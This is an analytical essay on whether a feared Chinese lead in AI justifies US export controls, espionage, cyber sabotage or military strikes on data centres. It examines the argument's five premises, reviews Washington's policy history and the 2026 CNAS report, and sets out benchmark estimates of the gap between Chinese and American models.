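# The argument from a Chinese lead in AI, and whether it justifies export controls, sabotage or strikes on data centres

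## The argument and the measures it is used to support

The China-lead argument is that a Chinese lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would shift the balance of power so far that the United States is justified in acting to prevent it. American officials and analysts have used it to defend limits on selling chips to China. Some have extended it to espionage and cyber sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) released in August 2026, even considers military strikes on Chinese data centres. Much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which CNAS defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks.

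The United States leads in AI for now. In March 2026 an Anthropic model topped one global leaderboard, less than three per cent ahead of the best Chinese model, according to Stanford University figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Any measure the argument supports would therefore be based on a forecast of a Chinese lead.

### Chips and data centres

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large network of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. In pre-training, the most demanding stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. The resulting connection strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised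 chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

After that, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers (post-training), then run it for users (inference). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation during inference. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both training a model and running enough copies of it to matter.

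Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power that chips supply. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are published, but only one lab can use a chip at a time. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute because large numbers of chips are hard to hide, easy to count and possible to withhold, and because very few companies can make them. Nvidia chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips inside AI data centres. TSMC depends on one company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits.

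The chips working on a training run constantly exchange results, so developers usually pack them close together in enormous buildings. The largest by power in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It finds such sites from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

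China has much less AI compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

A rival's AI programme looks vulnerable to export controls and physical attack because it depends on scarce chips and a few huge buildings. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that data centres are large, fixed and costly, and that they depend on outside power, water and data lines which an attacker could also hit. In 2026 Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and banks and payment platforms lost digital services. The strikes are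 evidence that such buildings are vulnerable, but little evidence about whether attacks could stop an AI programme, which Iran was not trying to do. Vogt and Kollars add that sites inside China or the United States have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

An AI programme is also harder to stop than a single data centre. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a lab reproduce capable behaviour at low cost, in some cases from as few as 1,000 examples. Because it needs a stronger model to learn from, it helps a follower stay close but cannot by itself put the follower ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes techniques for spreading training over several sites, which reduce the dependence on any one of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that better algorithms may cut the amount of compute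 a dangerous system needs, that countries could build their own chip industries, and that some AI chips may be in sensitive military facilities. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that even a satellite picture of the right building does not show which models are on the machines.

Timing may be the most awkward problem for an attacker. Training a model takes many thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen. An attack during training could set the rival back by months, whereas a later one might destroy a great deal of hardware and still miss a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. The rival would then still have the model, but fewer chips to run it on.

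### The five premises

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes a neighbouring argument, about whether great powers would forcibly stop each other from building superintelligence (AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and recasts it as three claims leading to two conclusions. That makes it possible to doubt one claim without throwing out the rest. The China-lead argument needs the same treatment, and it has five premises:

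1. China could take the lead in advanced AI.
2. The lead would become lasting power.
3. The proposed measure would prevent this.
4. The harm and risk of the measure would be smaller than the harm avoided.
5. No milder measure would do.

Whether China could take the lead can largely be judged from test scores, chip counts and spending. These measures currently conflict, since Chinese models score close to American ones but China is well behind in chips. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese labs are short of compute, and that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. Anyone who expects a Chinese lead should be able to say where it would come from, such as better algorithms, domestically made chips or an American setback.

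Specialists disagree about whether a lead would become lasting power. No benchmark can show that it would, so the evidence comes from strategic theory and the history of earlier technologies. Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, raised the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" in Senate subcommittee testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. One example is a capability so good at finding holes in enemy cyber defences that its owner could win with the first blow. CNAS is more sceptical, because a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think the answer depends on whether AGI would let its owner disable a rival's nuclear weapons. The premise also requires the power to last,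 so a lead that the other side closes after eight months does not satisfy it unless the leader did something irreversible in the meantime.

Whether a measure would work depends on the measure, and so does the quality of the evidence. Export controls have several years of results. The evidence on sabotage and strikes on AI facilities is much weaker, consisting of simulations and some past attacks on other kinds of target. China would also react. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that Beijing will pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly keep up, and will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses. Pooling would give an attacker a bigger target, but concealment would make it harder to find, and it is hard to say beforehand which effect would be larger.

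The comparison of harms draws on trade data for the milder measures. For attacks, it draws on war games, law, ethics and the study of crises and escalation. Mitre warned in the same testimony that the quest for superiority in AGI "risks triggering rather than deterring conflict". Advocates can easily overlook that the harm avoided is a forecast, which counts only in proportion to its likelihood, while part of the harm done by an attack, the deaths and destruction, is close to certain.

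The last premise compares strikes with the alternatives. A defender of strikes has to show what export controls, better security at American labs and negotiation would fail to achieve, which takes evidence about those alternatives as well as about strikes. CNAS recommends both diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal Chinese technology, so it does not treat the milder options as exhausted.

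### Four measures in order of severity

Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad. The American rules of October 2022 barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted sales of the equipment and software used to make such chips. Export controls do economic harm, but they do not involve entering Chinese territory or networks, and a later government can lift them.

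The argument is also used to support espionage, in which agents or hackers copy secrets, from a lab's schedule to the weights of a finished model. CNAS wants the United States to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" AGI technology if China gets it first. Such theft could end a Chinese lead by letting the United States catch up, but it could not stop China from building or running the system. A government would also have to spy on a lab's progress to know when to take a more drastic step.

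Cyber sabotage might corrupt a training run or shut down the cooling that the chips depend on. Kinetic attack means destroying data centres with missiles and bombs. It would probably kill people, it would be hard to deny, and no later government could reverse it. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while kinetic attacks are the "final option" and carry the most risk of escalation.

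The premises have to be stronger at each step up this order. A little arithmetic makes the point. Let P be the chance that, if Washington does nothing, China gains a lead that becomes lasting power. Let D be the harm that would do, r the fraction by which a measure cuts the chance, and C the expected cost of the measure, including retaliation. The measure is worth taking only if

P × r × D > C

In an invented example, D is 100, and export controls cut P, the chance of lasting Chinese dominance, by a fifth while doing 1 unit of harm. The controls are worthwhile if 20P is more than 1, so they break even when P is 5%. Strikes cut P by half but bring a 10% risk of a war as bad as that dominance, for an expected harm of 10. Compared with doing nothing, strikes break even when P is 20%. But the fifth premise requires a comparison with the controls, and strikes add a benefit of only 30P for 9 more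 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 30%. If the war would be three times as bad as Chinese dominance, which is not an outlandish assumption about two nuclear powers, the threshold rises to about 97%.

None of these figures is an estimate, and different ones would move the thresholds a long way, but under most reasonable choices the threshold for strikes would still be well above the one for export controls. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can consistently accept the argument for export controls and reject it for strikes, because 10% is above the first threshold and well below the second.

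More forceful measures also require more exact knowledge. Export controls can do some good even if officials don't know which Chinese lab is ahead or where it trains its models. A saboteur has to know which systems to enter. Whoever orders a strike has to be right about four things at once: which building matters, how far the work inside has got, whether copies exist elsewhere and how soon China could rebuild.

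The premise that the measure would work does not always become harder to support as the measures become more severe, since a strike might succeed where export controls had been evaded. But the failure of controls would only remove one milder alternative to strikes. The case for strikes would still need its own evidence that they would work and of how much harm they would do.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

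A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. If a man in a bar draws back his fist and the person in front of him shoves him over before he can swing, the shove is pre-emptive. Breaking the arm of a man who has attacked no one, because he has signed up for boxing lessons and might pick a fight next year, is preventive.

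A strike on a Chinese data centre to stop the development of AGI would normally be preventive, because the harm it aimed to avoid would still be several steps away. China would have to finish the system, the system would have to give China the power its opponents fear, and Chinese leaders would have to decide to use that power against the United States. If American intelligence found that China was about to launch an attack with an AI system it already had, a strike on the machines running that system could count as pre-emptive.

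Writers on AI do not always distinguish "preemptive" from "preventive". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, uses the phrase "preemptive sabotage". By the definitions above, sabotaging a project that is still months or years from producing a weapon is preventive, and calling it "preemptive" makes it sound like a response to an imminent attack.

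## Who has made the argument in Washington, and for which measures

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released, contains the first two premises of the China-lead argument. The commissioners wrote that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends do not change. They added that advances in AI build on themselves and bring significant first-mover advantages, which is a mild form of the claim that a lead would last.

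The commissioners called their starting points "convictions", and the word fits, because the executive summary gives no figures for Chinese research, chips or military AI. They also denied that AI was a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, or that the competition resembled the race to the moon. If they were right, a Chinese lead would build up gradually in the economy, the intelligence services and the armed forces, with no single moment when the United States had to step in.

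They wanted Washington to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, admit more skilled immigrants, and stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. They also wanted export controls, agreed with allies, on the machines that make advanced chips. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all trade in technology. They also proposed talks with rivals on how AI might make a crisis less stable. Their ten-year forecast runs until 2031, so it is too early to judge it.

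Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave up the fixed margin eighteen months later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, he said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". With that goal, a government never reaches a point where it can stop tightening controls, as it could with a two-generation lead, and every Chinese advance becomes a reason for another restriction. The Biden administration issued its chip rules three weeks after the speech.

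Sullivan was talking about logic and memory chips, however. He mentioned AI only as one of several computing technologies, and he gave biotechnology and clean energy the same rank. He said that America's competitor was determined to overtake it and would spend almost without limit, but he did not estimate how close it was. As evidence that export controls could work, he said Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment. That is some evidence that controls can hurt a country that is fighting a war and makes few advanced chips of its own, but poor evidence that they could hold back AI in China, which had a chip industry and time to adapt.

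He also did not think a large lead was worth a war. He later described the Biden approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" combined with intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict.

### AGI enters the argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT was released. The most detailed case for treating AGI as a question of national power came from outside the government, in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He tried to explain how a short lead could become a decisive one, which the NSCAI had left out.

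Aschenbrenner began with the compute used in training, which was growing roughly threefold a year. Better algorithms were providing a similar gain, and the two multiplied to a tenfold gain every year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He argued that a gain of that size had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, and that another would make AGI plausible by 2027. AGI systems could then do AI research themselves. He thought millions of copies might make ten years of progress in algorithms in one year or less, and the result would be superintelligence.

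The military part of the argument depends on that acceleration. Aschenbrenner compared the outcome to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few of its own soldiers. If AI research speeds up tenfold, a one-year lead at the right moment is equivalent to ten years of progress at the old pace. His second premise is therefore no stronger than his forecast of automated research, which rests on extrapolation and analogy.

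He was more concrete than the NSCAI about the first premise. He wrote that China could win by making enough chips at home, building power stations faster than the United States, and stealing the algorithms and weights of American labs, whose security he considered weak. So he mainly asked for defensive and industrial measures, such as much tighter security at the labs, big computing clusters on American soil, and eventually a government-led AGI project with allies. He also wanted the United States to use its lead to offer China a deal. He argued that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work that a close race would not.

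In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made the idea its top recommendation of the year. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. It offered little evidence that Beijing was running a similar programme.

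That gap matters because the case for a crash programme depends on China also racing to build AGI. The United States began the original Manhattan Project partly from fear of a German bomb, but the German programme never came close to producing one. A defender of the commission can reply that no one in Washington knew this in 1942, and that a government that waits for proof may wait too long. But a very public American dash for AGI would also give Beijing a reason to start its own, and anyone who believes that AGI would be decisive should expect Chinese leaders to find that reason compelling.

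In January 2025 SCSP, still led by Schmidt, addressed a memo on AGI to the incoming president. Five months later Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a talk called *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall described AGI as a "black swan" that would invalidate most of the assumptions behind military planning. He spoke of AI that could design new bioweapons in minutes, and of thousands of autonomous drones killing a country's leaders overnight. These examples describe what AGI might do if it arrived, and are not evidence that China would have it first.

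Beall's programme, "protect, promote, prepare", combined export controls and deterrence with diplomacy towards China. He said that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world and are spreading. This counts against the harshest measures, because an attacker who destroyed the largest Chinese site would still have to worry about the rest.

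Other writers use the balance of power to argue for building more data centres. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a "narrow window" in which to pull ahead. They calculate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or some 2% of American national income. Construction on that scale could waste a great deal of money, but it involves no sabotage of Chinese networks or strikes on Chinese data centres. The case for it also depends much less on the second premise, since data centres are useful to their owners even if no country gains lasting dominance from them.

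### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration has used the first two premises in its public statements but has been inconsistent about the measures. Its AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for American dominance in AI and tighter enforcement of the chip controls. President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip much more powerful than the earlier rules had allowed, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, Janet Egan and James Sanders warn that the decision threatens one of American AI's main advantages over Chinese AI.

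Officials who favoured the sales, including David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, argued that China would stay dependent on American technology if it could buy some of it, and would build its own industry faster if it could not. The two camps disagreed about the third premise. Both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they differed over whether selling chips or withholding them would keep it there.

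Many in Congress wanted stricter rules. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. Negotiators left the act out of the final bill that December.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and according to CNAS they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The administration may still fear a Chinese lead, but it sells China advanced chips and negotiates with it about AI, so it evidently does not regard every step towards such a lead as intolerable. A think-tank paper about air strikes therefore may not reflect official intentions.

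### Yudkowsky's air strikes

The best-known earlier proposal to bomb data centres came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for two decades about the danger of AI escaping human control. In a March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

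Yudkowsky's reason was that he expected a superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone, whoever had built it. He therefore doesn't need the first two premises of the China-lead argument. Whether China is ahead doesn't matter to his case, and the builder would not hold lasting power because the builder would be dead. In his view, an American data centre that broke the halt would be as legitimate a target as a Chinese one, and he asked governments not to treat the matter as a contest between nations.

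So the two arguments lead to opposite policies for the United States itself. Yudkowsky wants it to stop building AI, while someone who wants to strike China in order to stay ahead wants it to continue. In Yudkowsky's view, continuing would only mean that a company from a different country caused the disaster. Advocates of a strike on China also cannot use his reason for risking nuclear war, which is that he thinks the alternative is human extinction. In the China-lead argument, the alternative is a world in which Beijing is much stronger than Washington, which would be very bad for many people, but nearly all of them would survive.

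Yudkowsky's proposal also differs from the China-lead argument in that an international agreement would come before any strike, so a government would know in advance which conduct would bring one on. The rule would apply to every state, and a state could avoid attack by following it. Under the China-lead argument, China could avoid a strike only by agreeing to stay behind. Critics can still doubt that the great powers would ever sign the international agreement, or that a nuclear state outside it would accept the bombing of its data centres.

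### The CNAS report

By the end of 2025, Washington think tanks were discussing the use of force. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) described a debate with proposals ranging from an AGI Manhattan Project to military pre-emption, and it recommended humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible. CNAS published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Stokes is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama White House.

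He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and uses what he calls "informed speculation" to ask how the United States and China would behave. He is cautious about China's aims, describing AGI as a rising priority for Beijing but not its guiding goal. He also describes five ways in which AGI might shift power, with limits on each. He then divides the future into four successive phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it.

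The choices about force arise mainly in the middle of that sequence. Stokes thinks a Chinese lead could come from a "surprise technological breakthrough", and he points to Chinese progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. A surprise would make a strike hard to plan, because intelligence agencies would have to find the right machines in time despite having missed the breakthrough.

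Of its nine recommendations, the one CNAS makes on force is that Washington hold a "scenario exercise" on when it might intervene against Chinese work on AGI, and how. In such an exercise, officials play out an imagined crisis. A referee gives them intelligence reports, some of them incomplete or wrong, and they decide what to do and then face the response of a team playing China. The exercise might show that a strike was feasible. It might equally show that the players could not agree on whether China was close, or that they had bombed a data centre when the weights were in another province.

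Stokes asks the government to examine diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options for intervening. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the website Futurism, quotes him as saying that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". According to press accounts, the kinetic attacks he ranks last include both preventive strikes before China has AGI and attacks on the data centres that train and run a finished system. He adds that American agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and consider the risk of a general war.

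At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared the task to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn how the weapons worked before they could work out the implications for policy. This limited advice is sensible, because a president who first asks how to recognise Chinese AGI during a crisis will get a bad answer.

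The comparison also shows a weakness in the plan. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but Stokes warns that AGI may emerge in a way that is neither discrete nor observable, so that his four phases blur together. There may then be no detectable moment when China is "on the cusp". To help with this, he also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. But if tracking cannot show whether a country is two months or two years from AGI, nobody can carry out an order to strike at the cusp.

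Stokes defends the plan to steal Chinese AGI by arguing that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property justifies it "legally and normatively", though he concedes that American intelligence has for decades not been organised to collect technological secrets. This is a weak justification, because one country's theft does not by itself justify another's, but the plan has practical advantages over strikes. It would be needed only if China actually built AGI, and it would leave the data centres and the people in them unharmed. For now there is less to steal than the recommendation implies, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Beijing probably would not let a company publish the weights of a system that it believed would decide the balance of power.

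The threshold calculation in the previous section largely explains why a writer who doubts that AGI would bring automatic dominance would still want the Pentagon to rehearse stopping it by force. An exercise costs little and kills no one, so even a small chance of a decisive Chinese lead is enough to justify it. A person who expects to reject strikes could support the exercise in order to have better grounds for rejecting them. The low threshold applies only to the exercise, so the case for rehearsing a strike does not justify carrying one out.

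Publishing the idea lets Chinese planners read it, and a government that fears for its data centres can spread them out, bury them or conceal what they are for. That would make the monitoring Stokes wants harder and an eventual strike less likely to succeed.

### Headlines and replies

Much of the press made the report sound more aggressive than its list of recommendations. In its headline, TechRadar reported Stokes as saying that the United States should bomb Chinese data centres to prevent AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry written by AI software for the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, called the strikes a "recommendation". Futurism's headline, which used "consider", was more accurate. Wilkins and TechRadar both wrongly told readers that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, when he assumes it for the sake of analysis.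 TechRadar also turned his remark that cyberattacks "might not" provoke large-scale retaliation into a statement that they wouldn't.

Stokes proposed more than a tabletop exercise. He put preventive bombing on the list of things for the government to examine, and he asked agencies to find out what would justify it. He seems to want Washington to prepare for the decision, but he has not said which way it should go. CNAS's other publications also make varied recommendations. CNAS lists an article in which Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urge Trump to discuss military AI with Xi, and a report in which Remler argues for dropping the relative framing of an "AI race" and measuring the absolute dangers of Chinese systems.

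The two most direct objections came from William Hartung, who studies arms policy at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington. He warned that strikes could start "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He also thought it the height of recklessness to attack data centres because of how China "might or might not" use them in future. Stokes agrees that there is a risk of war, so on the first objection they differ over how large that risk is. The second objection is more fundamental. It would apply even if China somehow did not retaliate, because the people in the building would have died for a use of AI that might never have happened.

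The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed how close CNAS is to the government. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy in the White House, and the newspaper suggested that Stokes's ideas could also reach the White House. It said that American restrictions on technology had gone from a contest over rules to fantasies of force, and that no country's computers, chip plants or power grids would be safe if others could label them strategic threats.

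Some of this is unfair. The Global Times treated Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had aimed to influence policy from the start, but in context he was explaining how officials should learn about an unfamiliar technology. The newspaper also has an obvious interest in making Washington look dangerous. Still, the fact that a party newspaper called the mere discussion of strikes terrorism is modest evidence that Beijing would find it difficult to ignore a real one, which matters for the fourth premise. An editorial cannot show what Chinese leaders would order.

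The editorial's concern about precedent applies to Americans too. TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres if it feared American AGI. Stokes's terms raise the same question, because he writes of a leading state and a laggard state, and in 2026 the laggard is China. An American who accepts preventive strikes by the country that is behind must either grant China that right now or explain why the two cases differ. They could answer that a democracy would use AGI with more restraint, which may be true, but Chinese leaders would not believe it and would act on their own beliefs.

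### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that people who profit from a race have promoted the belief that there is one, and they can point to examples from the beginning. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) noted that the NSCAI's fifteen members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. All three companies sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended a national research infrastructure that would partly consist of it. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission that proposed the AGI Manhattan Project, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm that bets on AGI by the time *Situational Awareness* came out.

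An essay in The Wire China calls the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading. According to the essay, AI companies warn that America's future is at risk if China reaches AGI first, and use this to ask for energy infrastructure and lighter regulation. The companies would profit from both whether or not China was racing, which is a good reason to examine the evidence for the story closely.

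Citing reporting by WIRED, Transformer also connects the key work on the 2022 chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the NSCAI. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House. They shared an outlook and had good access, which is different from having a financial stake in the outcome.

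Financial interest explains the export controls poorly. Nvidia lost Chinese sales because of them and lobbied against them. It is also not obvious why a company that owns enormous data centres would want governments to get used to the idea of bombing such buildings. Commercial self-interest explains demands for subsidies, power stations and light regulation much better than it explains the harsher measures.

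Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds little evidence that China's leaders are in an all-out race to superintelligence, and he worries that American talk of such a race could start one, which would make the argument's first premise truer. That risk would exist even if every American who talked that way were sincere and had no financial stake.

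People who stand to gain from an argument may still be right. Their interest matters very little when others can check the claim, as with chip production or test scores. It matters more when the audience has to take the speaker's word, as with a chief executive's feeling that AGI is two years away or an official's account of secret intelligence about Chinese plans.

Schmidt chaired a national commission, founded a think tank that wrote a memo to the president, and co-wrote a paper proposing the MAIM deterrence regime. By 2025 a reader in Washington who didn't know of his role in all three could have concluded that several groups had independently reached the same view of AI and national power.

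## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI

The premise that China could take the lead is easier to check than the other four, because most leading Chinese labs publish their models and anyone with enough hardware can test them. Recent estimates mostly put those models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. That range is wide for a measurement, and much of it comes from differences in how people count the months.

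### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as faults to repair in a piece of software, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. Models often take different benchmarks, and the older ones become useless once every model scores close to 100%, so testers combine many of them into one scale. They give each problem a difficulty and each model an ability, then look for the values that best fit all the results, much as an examiner might compare pupils who had sat different papers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works this way. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten:

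odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model that solves a given problem half the time would solve it about 91% of the time after gaining 400 points.

Epoch AI has a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. To turn points into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best American model scored at most one point higher. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day, and Epoch AI averages the lags for every day.

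For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published that spring. The best American score had been about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day it came out. Without a better Chinese model, the lag would have grown to six months over the next month, then dropped again with the next strong Chinese release. The measured lag is therefore usually smaller on the day of a big Chinese launch than it was a week earlier.

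### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI used this method and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it reached fourteen in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier of the index in those years was American.

Epoch AI's May 2026 figure of four months is for how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, lag behind closed ones, regardless of country. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between Chinese and American models, because most of the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba sells access to some of its strongest models without publishing their weights, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of their weaker ones. The two figures therefore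 don't show that China has cut its lag from seven months to four. Epoch AI's previous figure for open-weight models, which covered 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so their lag behind closed models grew slightly.

Epoch AI also judged ties more generously in the open-weight comparison. Benchmark results are noisy, so it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as caught up with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. With the same models and tests, the lag was four months under this rule and six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is equivalent to nearly seven months of progress.

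Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the lag, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Labs can train towards public tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, show the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were then very recent. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On an unpublished CAISI benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

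CAISI found a bigger discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own scores implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI's tests put it at about eight. CAISI is part of the American government and may prefer to find Chinese models behind, but it also reported a result that was unlikely to reassure Washington, judging GLM-5.2 to be only four months behind in cyber skills.

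The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same figure for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 of these tasks, with five attempts at each, and found DeepSeek V4-Pro about five months behind. It also tested the models on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, but V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models have gained ground. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber skills and do not show whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models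 made in April 2026.

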